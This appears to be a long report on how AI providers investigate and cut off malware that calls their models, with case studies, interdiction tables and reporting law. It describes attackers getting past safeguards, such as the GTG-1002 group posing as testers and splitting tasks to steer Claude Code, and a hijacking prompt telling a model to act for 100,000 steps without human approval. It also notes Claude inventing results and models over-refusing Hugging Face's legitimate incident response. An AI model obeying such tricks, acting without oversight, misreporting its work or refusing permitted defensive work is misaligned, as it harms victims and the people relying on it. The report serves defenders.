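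- Specialized Access covers authorised testing of critical infrastructure and research into the most severe techniques.

Anthropic's usage policy still applies at every level. Approval is good evidence that someone does security work, but it doesn't prove that a particular target agreed to a test. Someone else may also be using the approved person's key. A provider should still investigate an approved account, but ask the account holder before blocking it.

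Researchers pose a similar problem, but they have no client to vouch for them. The security company ESET announced PROMPTLOCK in August 2025 as AI-powered ransomware, before it emerged that university researchers had built it. ESET's analysts had the program but could not tell from it that academics had written it. If PROMPTLOCK had used a commercial API instead of a local model, the account's link to a university might have been the only sign of the program's purpose.

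Darktrace, another security company, did use a commercial service. *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* (Zorz, 2026) describes a laboratory test in which the company's researchers used stolen Claude keys to steer Anthropic's coding assistant through its memory stores, then moved a 1 GB file out through Anthropic's API. In Anthropic's logs, the test could look like a real theft in progress.

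Researchers can avoid much of this confusion by telling the provider beforehand which accounts and addresses they will use, and when. A criminal could send the same notice, so the provider should confirm it with the researcher's university or company. Independent researchers will find it hardest to prove who they are, because they may have only their published work to point to.

### The cost of too much suspicion

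Refusing anything that resembles an attack is one possible response to the Gemini CLI case, with disadvantages that Hugging Face experienced in July 2026. An autonomous AI agent system broke into part of its production infrastructure, collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend.

Hugging Face wanted AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 actions. Its staff first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the safeguards cannot distinguish someone responding to an attack from the attacker. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused "a large part of that work". The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese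 company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers.

Cisco Talos calls this kind of obstacle a "safety penalty" and writes that it delayed Hugging Face's response. Hugging Face reported no delay and wrote that AI had let it finish in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face's account is the better evidence because its staff did the work, so the refusals probably delayed it less than Talos implies. They would have hindered a small company much more if it had no hardware for a large model and nobody who knew how to run one.

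The refusals also put the providers at a disadvantage, because they could no longer see the work once it moved to Hugging Face's computers. Hugging Face saw an advantage in the move, because the stolen credentials in the log never left its systems. It also wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

OpenAI later disclosed that a combination of its own models, including an unreleased one, had driven the intrusion. A provider that traces an attack to an account should therefore check whether the account is one of its own.

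Safeguards can also block people who aren't investigating anything. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude Code about new settings for Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. Claude Code blocked the question as a breach of Anthropic's policy.

In both cases the provider blocked requests and left the account open. Closing it would harm the customer far more, particularly if the customer were dealing with a breach and ran its products through the same account.

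### From alert to appeal

The error message Helton received linked to a form for requesting an adjustment under the Cyber Verification Program. The form is useful to someone who expects to ask similar questions again. But customers use it to describe how they use Claude, not to contest the original decision, so it isn't quite an appeal. Someone who has lost a whole account needs a person to review that decision.

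Investigators will often have to act before they are sure, so they need a procedure that limits the harm when they are wrong. It could have four steps.

1. Gather the evidence. Investigators should compare the flagged requests with the account's earlier use, and save the relevant records before routine deletion removes them. They should note which of the four answers each piece of evidence supports, and give no weight to claims of permission made in a prompt.

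2. Make a provisional finding. This should name the likeliest answer, the strongest alternative and the evidence that would change the investigators' minds. For the accounting firm, it might be that malware is using the firm's own key, unless an employee can explain the prompts.

3. Take an action that the provider can reverse. Pausing one key does less harm than closing an account, and a paused key can work again within minutes. The provider should then contact the owner through details that were on file before the suspicious activity began, since a thief who controls the account may have changed them. If the evidence points to an infected computer, the owner should clean it before getting a new key.

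4. Offer an appeal to someone who did not make the first decision. The customer should learn the general reason for the restriction and what proof would lift it, without details that would help an attacker avoid the next check. The owner of a stolen key could identify which requests were genuine, a tester could name a client, and a researcher could name a university or earlier publications. A customer who is responding to a live attack needs an answer within hours. Attackers can appeal too, but they would have to supply facts that the provider can check.

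## Choosing how to cut the malware off

Interdiction is any step a provider takes to interrupt malware's use of its model. The mildest step is to refuse a single request, and the most drastic is to close every account that seems connected to the attack. A provider often has to choose among these steps before its investigators have finished.

The effect of cutting off access depends on what the malware does when the model stops responding. LAMEHUG carried no commands of its own, so it would have had nothing to run. PROMPTSPY gives its operator remote control of a phone whether or not Gemini responds. A provider can test this in a laboratory if it has a copy of the malware, but must guess if it has only the API traffic.

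### Six possible actions

The entries in this table are inferences from how API accounts and the documented malware work.

| Action | Speed | Can the provider undo it? | Who else it affects | Evidence lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the request | Immediate, if a rule already recognises it | Yes, at once | Customers who send similar requests | Little, because the requests keep coming |
| Slow the account | Minutes | Yes, at once | The owner's other programs | Little |
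| Revoke the key | Minutes | Easily if it only paused the key | Everything the owner runs on that key | Later requests, unless the provider logs failed ones |
| Close linked accounts | Hours or days | Slowly, through appeals | Customers linked by coincidence | Anything stored in the accounts and not copied first |
| Improve classifiers | Hours for a simple rule, weeks for retraining | A rule easily, retraining less so | Every customer with similar requests | Little |
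| Watch before acting | No preparation, but the attack continues | No, because the harm to victims stands | Current and future victims | None |

Refusing a request does the least harm if the provider has mistaken a legitimate customer for malware, because the customer's next request can still succeed. Refusal works best against an implant with a fixed prompt.

Slowing an account works only against malware that needs many replies or quick ones. LAMEHUG needed about two replies per machine, so a limit of one request a minute would barely have delayed it. The same limit would badly hamper PROMPTSPY, which needs a fresh reply for every tap. If the provider delayed an answer by more than 60 seconds, NIK C2's implant would give up, and the operator might blame a slow connection.

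Revoking an API key stops everything that depends on it, including the owner's products if the key was stolen. The malware gets an error instead of an answer, so the attacker can quickly find out that the key no longer works.

Closing linked accounts can remove an attacker's spare accounts, but the links may be coincidences. A shared payment card is good evidence that the same person controls both accounts, while a shared internet address may only mean that two customers work in the same building. Before closing an account, the provider should copy the data it needs, because in a case like SesameOp the account holds the messages between the attacker and the implant.

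Better classifiers take longer, but they keep working when the attacker moves to a new account. A provider can start with a narrow rule that blocks the malware's exact wording, which will catch few innocent customers, and retrain its classifiers or model later. Retraining can block more than that exact wording, but it can also block legitimate work, as safeguards did when they kept Hugging Face's staff from investigating a real break-in.

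### Whether to let the attack continue

A provider that has found one malicious account may want to leave it open for a while, because closing it warns the attacker. The attacker might then abandon other accounts that investigators were about to find, or do something worse with the machines already infected.

The security company Avast had this problem in 2019 with Retadup, a worm that used other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Tom's Hardware's *Avast Commandeers Cryptomining Botnet With 850,000 Systems* reports that Avast had to avoid detection while it studied the worm, because Retadup could have enabled other attacks on the infected devices. Meanwhile, according to Dark Reading, Avast contacted the French gendarmerie at the end of March and the gendarmerie got permission to act in July, so the criminals kept control of the infected machines for at least three months.

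Waiting is harder to justify for a model provider than it was for Avast, because Avast was watching somebody else's server, while a provider that keeps answering the malware is supplying its instructions. Each further pair of replies to LAMEHUG would have helped it collect another victim's documents, and a provider that had discovered the malware would have known this. That knowledge may also affect the provider's legal liability.

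Suppose malware infects 50 computers a day, spread evenly over ten accounts, and the provider has found four of the accounts. Closing those four now would prevent 20 infections a day. Waiting two days to close all ten would allow 40 more infections, but would then prevent the 30 a day that would have continued through the other six. Within a day and a half of closing all ten, the wait would have prevented more infections than it allowed.

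That result assumes that the provider could not have found the other six accounts after closing the first four. If all ten send the same prompt, the provider could usually find the rest by its wording, even if the attacker knew about the closures, so waiting gains almost nothing. Waiting is easier to justify when a human operator types new prompts each time, as with NIK C2, and might change habits once warned.

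A provider can also stop answering the malware's requests but keep receiving them. An implant may keep sending requests after its key stops working, and each one reveals the address of an infected machine. Researchers do something similar when they take over an address that malware contacts, a technique called sinkholing. In September 2023, the French security company Sekoia acquired the single address used by one version of PlugX, a spying tool. Hundreds of thousands of internet addresses contacted it in the first weeks, according to Botconf's *Unplugging PlugX*.

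An experiment by the security company Symantec suggests that this could work with AI traffic too. The company set up a decoy, or honeypot, that posed as an unprotected AI service. Markovic (2026) reports in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* that the operators of an attack tool sent the decoy their entire working prompt, expecting a live model to carry it out. A day later, a second request arrived from another address, containing a hidden script for installing mining software. The honeypot captured both requests without running them.

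Returning errors to the malware while recording its requests is a better default than watching a live attack, because it gets much of the evidence without helping the attacker. The malware may stop sending requests after an error, however. Its requests may also contain victims' data, so the provider should record only what it needs to find victims and other accounts. If a provider keeps answering, it should set a deadline measured in hours and have someone outside the investigation approve it. It should stop answering at once if it sees passwords or documents leaving a new victim's machine.

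### PROMPTSPY and its replaceable key

PROMPTSPY poses as a banking app. ESET discovered it in February 2026 in samples uploaded to VirusTotal from Argentina. ESET had not seen it on its customers' devices, so it may be only a proof of concept. However, a website apparently distributed it, which suggests otherwise.

Once the victim installs the app and lets it use Android's accessibility features, PROMPTSPY shows a loading screen. Behind that screen, the malware opens the list of recent apps and tries to lock itself there so that Android or the user can't easily close it. The steps for locking an app vary between phones, so a fixed script would often fail.

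PROMPTSPY uses Gemini to get the steps for locking the app. It sends the text, type and position of everything on the screen, and Gemini returns an action, such as a long press at certain coordinates. The malware performs the action, then sends a description of the new screen to get the next action. This continues until Gemini's response indicates that the app is locked.

According to ESET, the malware used Gemini only for that. It doesn't need a language model for its main purpose, which is to let its operator see and control the phone remotely, or to capture the lock-screen PIN and record the screen. Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks the developers wanted to use Gemini for more, because a separate part of the program supplies the goal in each prompt and could supply other tasks.

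Suppose Google revokes the API key while 100 phones are infected, and 80 of them have already locked the app. Nothing changes on those 80. On the other 20, the malware can no longer get instructions for locking the app, so the user or the phone may close it. The operator can still control all 100 phones for as long as the malware is running.

The operator can then send a new Gemini key through the malware's own command-and-control channel, and the 20 phones can try again. Revoking the key therefore only delays the malware, perhaps briefly, depending on how soon the operator notices and whether there is a spare key. It is still worth doing because it has almost no downside for Google, unless the key belongs to an innocent customer.

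A rule that recognises the prompt should last longer. According to ESET, the model choice and the prompt are hardcoded in the malware and cannot be changed. Even if the goal can vary, as Google's analysts believe, the long instructions around it stay the same. Google could block requests containing those instructions, whichever API key they used, and the operator would have to distribute a new version of the malware. The version ESET analysed required the victim to install it manually.

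The rule would have to be narrow. PROMPTSPY's instructions describe the model as an assistant for automating Android, which also fits software that tests apps or helps disabled people use their phones. Training Gemini to refuse all such requests would harm the people who use that software far more than it would hinder one criminal.

Taking down the command-and-control server would do more than any of this, since the operator uses it both to control the phones and to deliver new keys. ESET traced the server to an address at Amazon, so Amazon could act where Google couldn't. The operator can also use the server to send the phones a new server address. If the server is taken down before that happens, the phones may never receive the new address.

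Google can act against PROMPTSPY in ways that most model providers can't. It disabled the assets associated with the malware, and Google Play Protect, a security service that is on by default on most Android phones, blocks the known versions. Google also runs Firebase Cloud Messaging, the notification service through which the operators can restart the malware. If the same malware had used a model from Anthropic or Mistral, the provider could have done little more than cut off the model's replies.

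### CLOSEDQUORUM and its four votes

CLOSEDQUORUM depends on language models much more heavily, because they choose each of its steps. It asks DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini in turn, then takes the action with the most votes. Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) lists four options:

- "Steal" starts three functions for taking credentials and other data.
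- "Inject" hides malicious code inside another process.
- "Persist" makes the malware survive a restart.
- "Move" does nothing in the copy that Cisco Talos analysed, because the program has no code for it.

Talos has not confirmed that anyone has used CLOSEDQUORUM in an attack. Fetterman found that the public build contained placeholder keys and a dummy webhook (an address to which a program can send messages automatically). The researchers therefore worked out the voting system from the code and never saw it run from start to finish. They did connect CLOSEDQUORUM's developer to posts on criminal forums about payment-card fraud.

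Suppose a working copy of the malware reaches a computer, and DeepSeek and Qwen vote to persist while Mistral and Gemini vote to steal. Markovic reported that ties go to DeepSeek first. The table shows what would happen if different providers cut the malware off and the remaining models voted as before.

| Who cuts it off | Votes left | What the malware does |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Persist 2, steal 2 | Persists, because DeepSeek breaks the tie |
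| Google | Persist 2, steal 1 | Persists |
| DeepSeek | Persist 1, steal 2 | Steals |
| Google and Mistral | Persist 2 | Persists |
| DeepSeek and Qwen | Steal 2 | Steals |
| Everyone except Google | Steal 1 | Steals |
| All four | None | Waits and tries again |

In this example, the result stays the same if only Google acts. If only DeepSeek acts, the result gets worse, because most of the remaining answers are for theft. Even after three companies have acted, the fourth model's answer is enough to keep the attack going. When all four models fail, the program defaults to a word that matches none of its functions, so it sleeps and tries again.

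A provider can't use this arithmetic to decide whether to act, because it doesn't see the other votes. If DeepSeek kept answering in the hope of outvoting a worse answer, it would be helping to choose how to attack a stranger's computer. Each provider should cut off the malware's access to its own API as soon as it has good evidence, and tell the other providers.

The four companies may not be the only ones involved. Talos's advice to defenders lists services that an infected machine might contact: DeepSeek, OpenRouter, Mistral, Gemini and the chat service Discord. The list doesn't include Qwen, but it does include OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models. This suggests the malware gets Qwen's vote through OpenRouter, in which case OpenRouter can revoke the key.

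If all the companies did act, the effect would probably last longer against CLOSEDQUORUM than against PROMPTSPY. CLOSEDQUORUM has no built-in way for a human to send it commands once it is running, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026). Its developer inserts the keys when building each copy, so an operator seems unable to give new keys to an infected computer without reinfecting it.

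Revoking the accounts' access would work better against this malware than slowing them, because a rate limit eventually resets and the malware could then try again. Even permanent revocation would not remove the malware from the computer or recover anything it had already stolen.

### Replies that would disable the malware

A provider controls what the malware receives, so instead of an error it could send a harmless instruction or one that shuts the malware down. Either instruction would take effect on a computer that doesn't belong to the provider or, in most cases, to its customer.

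Even an ordinary refusal needs care, because malware may run the model's reply as a command. LAMEHUG, for example, passed Qwen's replies to the command line unchecked. A refusal in ordinary sentences would normally produce only an error, but if it included a sample command, the computer might run it. The provider can avoid this by returning a standard API error with no text from the model.

Replies meant to be harmless can still do harm. A vote for "move" does nothing in the copy of CLOSEDQUORUM that Talos examined, so Google could have Gemini choose it every time. But a later version might include the code to carry out that vote, and the same answer could then help the malware spread. With PROMPTSPY, Google could falsely report that the app was locked, which should end the exchange. If it instead sent taps meant to remove the malware, it could press the wrong button on somebody's phone by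 mistake.

The provider could also mistake a legitimate customer for malware. Even if nine in ten of its alerts are correct, the tenth might flag an administrator who runs the altered commands on a company's servers. An error message would inconvenience that customer, but a false answer could do serious damage and would give every other customer a reason to distrust the model's output.

### What courts have allowed in botnet clean-ups

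Police have long faced a similar choice with ordinary botnets. Once they control the server that infected machines contact, they can stay silent or send the machines a command.

The closest precedent is the U.S. government's 2011 action against Coreflood, malware that stole banking passwords and had infected more than two million computers over nearly a decade. *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet* describes how the government seized five command-and-control servers and replaced them with its own. Coreflood kept collecting data when its server didn't answer, so leaving its requests unanswered would not have protected the victims. A federal court therefore let the government reply to infected computers in the United States with a command that temporarily stopped the malware. Officials promised not to look at anything stored on the computers, and owners could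 opt out.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction in Size* reports that the operation shrank the American part of the Coreflood botnet by nearly 90%. One hospital network with about 2,000 infected computers gained time to repair the damage without an emergency effort to stop further losses. The percentage is probably approximate, because the department's graph shows "beacons", the messages that infected computers send to the server, and one computer can send several a day, according to eWeek's *FBI Claims Victory in Neutralizing Coreflood, But Needs Time for Total Fix*. The fix was also temporary, since Coreflood started again whenever a computer restarted.

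The FBI went further in August 2023 against Qakbot, a botnet that criminals used to deliver ransomware. The agency redirected Qakbot's traffic through its own servers and instructed infected computers to download a file that uninstalled Qakbot. The Record reports that officials had court orders allowing them to do this. The file did not remove other malware that Qakbot had already installed.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* reports that 700,000 computers worldwide appeared to have been infected, including more than 200,000 in the United States. People often cite the 700,000 figure for this operation, but the FBI cleaned tens of thousands of computers, according to Krebs on Security (2023).

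The PlugX operation was smaller and more cautious. After Sekoia took over the malware's address, it found that it could order PlugX to delete itself. According to The Record, the researchers worried that a widespread clean-up could lead to legal challenges. They proposed "sovereign disinfection", under which each country would decide what to do about the machines on its own networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* describes two methods they proposed: the self-delete command, and a more advanced one that ran code to clean connected drives as well.

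For the American machines, the FBI tested the commands and confirmed that they did not affect the computers' legitimate functions or collect their contents. It then obtained nine warrants, the first in August 2024. By the time the last expired in January 2025, it had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. The FBI notified the owners through their internet providers.

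Retadup's removal involved much the same division of labour. Avast found a flaw that made it possible to remove the worm, and it prepared a replacement server, but the gendarmerie put that server in place. Victims' computers did not have to run any extra code, so the method was less intrusive than the uninstaller used against Qakbot.

In all these cases a private company could have helped with the technical work, but public authorities approved the command. A model provider should seek the same approval, even if it is as skilled as Avast or Sekoia.

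### Unauthorised-access law

The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to knowingly transmit a program, code or command and thereby intentionally damage a protected computer without authorisation. "Damage" includes impairing the availability of a program. Read literally, the Act could cover a command that deletes malware, since malware is a program.

A provider accused of unauthorised access has a good defence, which is that the infected computer contacted it and requested a response. This defence is weaker against the rule on transmitting commands, which applies regardless of who started the exchange. The provider's intent also matters. A provider that unknowingly sends LAMEHUG commands for copying documents does not intend any damage, but one that knowingly sends a deletion command intends to change the victim's computer.

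Prosecutors would have little reason to charge a company for removing malware. The risk of charges is greater if the command breaks something else, such as a hospital's booking system. The Act exempts lawfully authorised activity by law enforcement agencies, but it has no general exemption for companies that mean well.

British law creates a similar difficulty. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers unauthorised acts intended to impair the operation of a program, and it does not require that the computer's owner want the program. A provider with users in many countries would have to consider the law where each infected machine is, and an internet address gives only a rough idea of the machine's location.

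The owner's permission would solve most of the legal problem. When NIK C2 uses a victim's own key, OpenAI can identify the customer and ask for permission. But an owner who knows about the infection can disconnect the computer and have someone clean it properly, so a disabling reply would rarely be necessary.

For most malware that calls a model, a provider should send only an error. The argument for sending a command that disables the malware is strongest when the malware keeps doing harm without the model, as Coreflood did without its server. Even then, the provider should first write a fixed command rather than let a model improvise one, test it on a copy of the malware, and get a court order specifying which machines the command may reach.

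### Malware that a provider cannot cut off

None of these measures works if the attacker doesn't need the provider. PROMPTLOCK, for example, used an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on the infected machine. But a capable model takes up a lot of memory and may run slowly on an office computer, and the large download could attract attention.

Attackers can avoid that burden by taking over a model someone else is already running. The tool Symantec caught in its honeypot searches the internet for unprotected AI services and uses them to plan break-ins. Markovic reports that its prompt instructed the model to work for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human for approval, finding new targets, stealing databases and credentials, and installing mining software. The prompt also gave the model about 74 tools, including ones for controlling a botnet.

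This tool is an agent that runs attacks from outside, unlike an implant that calls a model from a victim's computer. But an implant could use the same hijacked services. Many of them accept requests in OpenAI's format, so malware written for a commercial API might need little more than a new address.

Symantec says the operators gain anonymity, make someone else pay, and avoid provider bans. Demand for such access seems high. The honeypot received more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses during the monitoring period. Most were searches for models, attempts to use stolen keys, or probes for exposed configuration files, so the figure doesn't measure how many people were running attacks.

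Some of the tool's targets are gateways that forward requests to a company's paid accounts with commercial providers. The provider still receives these prompts and can pause the gateway's key, though that also cuts off the company. If the attacker finds a private server running an open-weight model, only the server's owner, its hosting company or someone defending the network can intervene.

Nobody knows how many attackers would move to such servers after a ban. Fetterman had expected a boom in AI-enabled malware after LAMEHUG, but about a year later he could identify only roughly nine named families, according to TechSpot. CAIRN has since found about 20 more examples. These are too few cases to show where attackers go after a provider bans them.

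Revoking a known malicious key is worthwhile even if the malware's operator can switch to another model, because switching takes time. An implant like LAMEHUG, with its model and tokens fixed in advance, may not be able to switch at all. But the possibility of switching is a reason to avoid measures that burden thousands of honest customers for a small gain.

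## Warning victims, sharing evidence and publishing reports

After a provider cuts malware off, the victims still have to clean their computers and deal with any theft. Many don't know they've been attacked, and sometimes the provider is the only organisation that can tell them.

### Whom to warn, and with what

The owner of a stolen key is the easiest victim to reach, because the owner is a customer. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), shows that a stolen key can stay in use unnoticed for weeks. Attackers linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, stole AI keys from several companies and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, rotating them so that the requests blended in with the owners' traffic.

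A useful warning lists the times of the suspicious requests, the addresses they came from, the models used and the cost. The key's owner can compare the times with internal records to find which machine or program leaked the key. The warning should also remind the owner to clean any infected machine before installing a new key, since Anthropic found criminals distributing a program that kept collecting new credentials from a device after the victim had reset the old ones.

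An infected organisation that isn't a customer is harder to reach. If the provider has only an internet address, it can look up the network's operator in public registries, but the operator is often a broadband or cloud company. Many households or offices can share one address, and addresses get reassigned, so the operator needs the exact time of each request to work out which customer was using the address. The FBI reached PlugX's American victims through their internet providers. A model provider has less authority than the FBI, and an internet company might ignore its message or take it for a scam. A national cyber agency is more likely to get an answer.

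Sometimes the prompt identifies the victim. Passwords that NIK C2 steals may come with work email addresses, whose domains usually identify the employer. The provider should then telephone the organisation's security team rather than email it, because the attacker may be reading its email. One Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report took mail records from at least eight organisations.

The warning may also start a legal deadline. Under the GDPR, an organisation normally has 72 hours after it becomes aware of a personal data breach to notify its regulator. If the provider tells it only "you may be infected", the organisation has to spend some of that time finding out what happened.

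Other model providers need different information. In one of Anthropic's cases, a Russian-speaking criminal obtained production keys for several providers' models by feeding malicious instructions to an AI company's automated testing system. The attacker then targeted roughly 30 AI companies in about four days with similar techniques. If those attacks were evenly spread, a warning at the end of the first day would have reached about 22 of the companies before they were targeted.

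The table suggests what to send to each recipient.

| Recipient | How to reach them | Useful evidence | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of a stolen key | Contact details on file before the theft | Times, addresses, models and costs | Data stolen from other victims |
| Organisation known only by its address | Its internet company or a national cyber agency | The address, exact times and any known signs of the malware | Passwords and the contents of files |
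| Another model provider | Its security team | The fixed wording of the prompt, and any of that provider's keys | The identity of uninvolved customers |
| National cyber agency | Its incident-reporting service | Affected addresses, prompts and malware samples | Personal data that doesn't help to identify the threat |
| Police | The force that handles cybercrime | Account and payment records, if the law allows | Records outside the scope of a legal demand |

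### Reports that the law requires

Warning a victim is mostly voluntary, but some AI companies must report serious incidents to a government. Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires this of providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it.

The Act doesn't set deadlines for these reports, but the EU's Code of Practice does. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may follow the Code or demonstrate compliance in another way, and that the European Commission could start enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026. According to the text of the Code on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a signatory must send an initial report to the EU's AI Office within:

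- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

The deadline runs from the day the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model helped to cause the harm counts as awareness. The first report covers the basic facts and the company's response. The company can submit an analysis of the cause later, including the inputs that produced the harmful output, but it must save those inputs before its usual 30-day deletion. It then has to keep its documentation for at least five years.

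It is unclear whether ordinary malware is serious enough to report. A cyberattack like LAMEHUG's theft of documents from Ukrainian officials would fit the five-day category if it hit an EU ministry and counted as serious. But the Code doesn't define a serious cybersecurity breach, and it gives priority to the Act's definitions. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death or serious harm to property, and doesn't list cyberattacks separately. On a narrow reading, a document theft would count only if it led to one of those results. A cautious signatory should report a confirmed theft from a ministry, but reporting every infected laptop would overwhelm the AI Office.

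A model can be too small for the reporting requirement to apply, whatever harm the malware does. The Qwen model that LAMEHUG used has 32 billion parameters and was probably trained with less than the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A small model can write commands for stealing files as well as a large one, so the threshold is a poor guide to which malware does damage.

The Commission doesn't treat a serious incident report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, though the law firm questions whether this will hold in practice. The Commission published a standard reporting form on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

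The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires incident reports only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and encourages them for smaller models. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

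For malware, the relevant kind of critical safety incident is harm from a "catastrophic risk". A single incident would have to contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, and the model would have to carry out the cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. NIK C2 probably wouldn't meet the oversight condition because a person types its prompts, but CLOSEDQUORUM might, because models vote on each step it takes.

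Malware could cause $1 billion in damage by spreading widely, but at $10,000 per victim it would need more than 100,000 victims, and a court would have to treat them all as one incident. The law also excludes information that the public can easily find elsewhere. A developer could argue that this exclusion covers the standard Windows commands that LAMEHUG requested.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. Like California's law, it targets catastrophic harm from the largest models, so it would cover almost none of the malware on record.

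The table applies the European and Californian tests to three possible attacks, assuming that each involves a model large enough for both sets of rules to apply.

| Attack | EU Code of Practice | California |
|---|---|---|
| Malware copies documents at an EU ministry | Probably, within five days | No |
| Malware steals one accounting firm's passwords | Probably not serious enough | No |
| Malware permanently disables part of a power grid | Yes, within two days | Only if the attack is autonomous and passes the threshold for casualties or damage |

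California's emergency office must report to the state legislature every year on the incidents it has reviewed. The first report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Almost none of the known cases of malware using AI models would qualify, so a first report that lists no cyberattacks would not be evidence that this use had stopped.

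### An American sharing law on short-term renewals

The main American law on sharing evidence is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It doesn't require companies to share anything, but it protects them from some lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share signs of a cyber threat with one another or the federal government.

The Act allows this sharing despite other laws, which could include the Stored Communications Act's limits on disclosing customers' prompts. Under the Act that allows sharing, threat indicators include information that identifies malicious command and control. The fixed part of a LAMEHUG prompt would probably qualify, because the malware uses it to obtain commands. Before sharing, a provider must remove personal information that it knows isn't directly related to the threat, such as the contents of a victim's files.

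The protections expired at the end of September 2025. Congress has since renewed them for short periods, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The latest renewal lasts until 11 December 2026, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.

A longer renewal has support from both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long-term renewal to include an amendment barring the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Business groups have tried to get around the dispute by asking Congress to put a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill, according to Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*.

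The practical effect so far seems modest. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen much change in sharing, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. A model provider that has never shared prompts could be discouraged in the same way, since its lawyers would have to approve a programme whose legal protection could disappear in a week.

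Daniel thinks the law's existing definitions could cover much of what companies need to share about AI, but he would add terms for newer problems such as distillation. He also said the federal cybersecurity agency had been issuing fewer alerts because of staff and budget cuts. A provider that relies on that agency to warn victims may therefore wait longer for help.

### Voluntary channels between companies

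The Frontier Model Forum is the obvious place for model providers to warn one another. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Because the agreement covers only members, the forum is less useful against malware that draws on several models. CLOSEDQUORUM, for example, queries models from four companies, and only Google was a founder.

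The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, adds a promise to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but not Google, and that the text sets no deadlines. A promise with no deadline would have done little to help the 30 AI companies that one criminal attacked in four days.

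A direct message between security teams is probably the fastest channel, and Microsoft used it to share its findings about SesameOp with OpenAI. It works only if the two companies have each other's contact details and enough trust to act on a report. Small hosts, such as those behind Hugging Face's router, are the least likely to have either.

### Anthropic's account of an espionage campaign

Providers also publish accounts of their investigations. The best-known is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which describes a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. The attackers used Claude Code to run attacks from outside their targets' networks. The report shows how a provider describes an incident when it holds most of the evidence, although this case didn't involve malware that calls a model.

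Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025. The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a few of the attempts had succeeded.

The human operators chose the targets. They told Claude they worked for legitimate security companies and were running defensive tests, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked routine. Several copies of Claude then worked in parallel, searching for exposed services, testing weaknesses, collecting credentials and sorting stolen data by its intelligence value. Claude also kept detailed records, which apparently helped the group hand its access to other teams.

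People stepped in at a few points. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data from a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes choosing what to steal.

Anthropic estimated from the pace and volume of requests that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, but it isn't clear what this percentage measures. Measured by time, people did between about 1% and 14% of the work in the two examples, mostly less than the 10–20% the estimate leaves for them. The estimate may be based on the number of decisions or give more weight to difficult work, but outsiders can't recalculate it. It is also a poor guide to quality, because Claude sometimes invented results or presented public information as a discovery,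 so the operators had to check what it told them.

Anthropic investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it found them. It notified affected organisations "as appropriate", shared information with authorities and industry partners, and improved its classifiers. If the EU Code's five-day deadline had applied, the first official report would have been due about halfway through the investigation. Anthropic published its account in November, about two months after the discovery.

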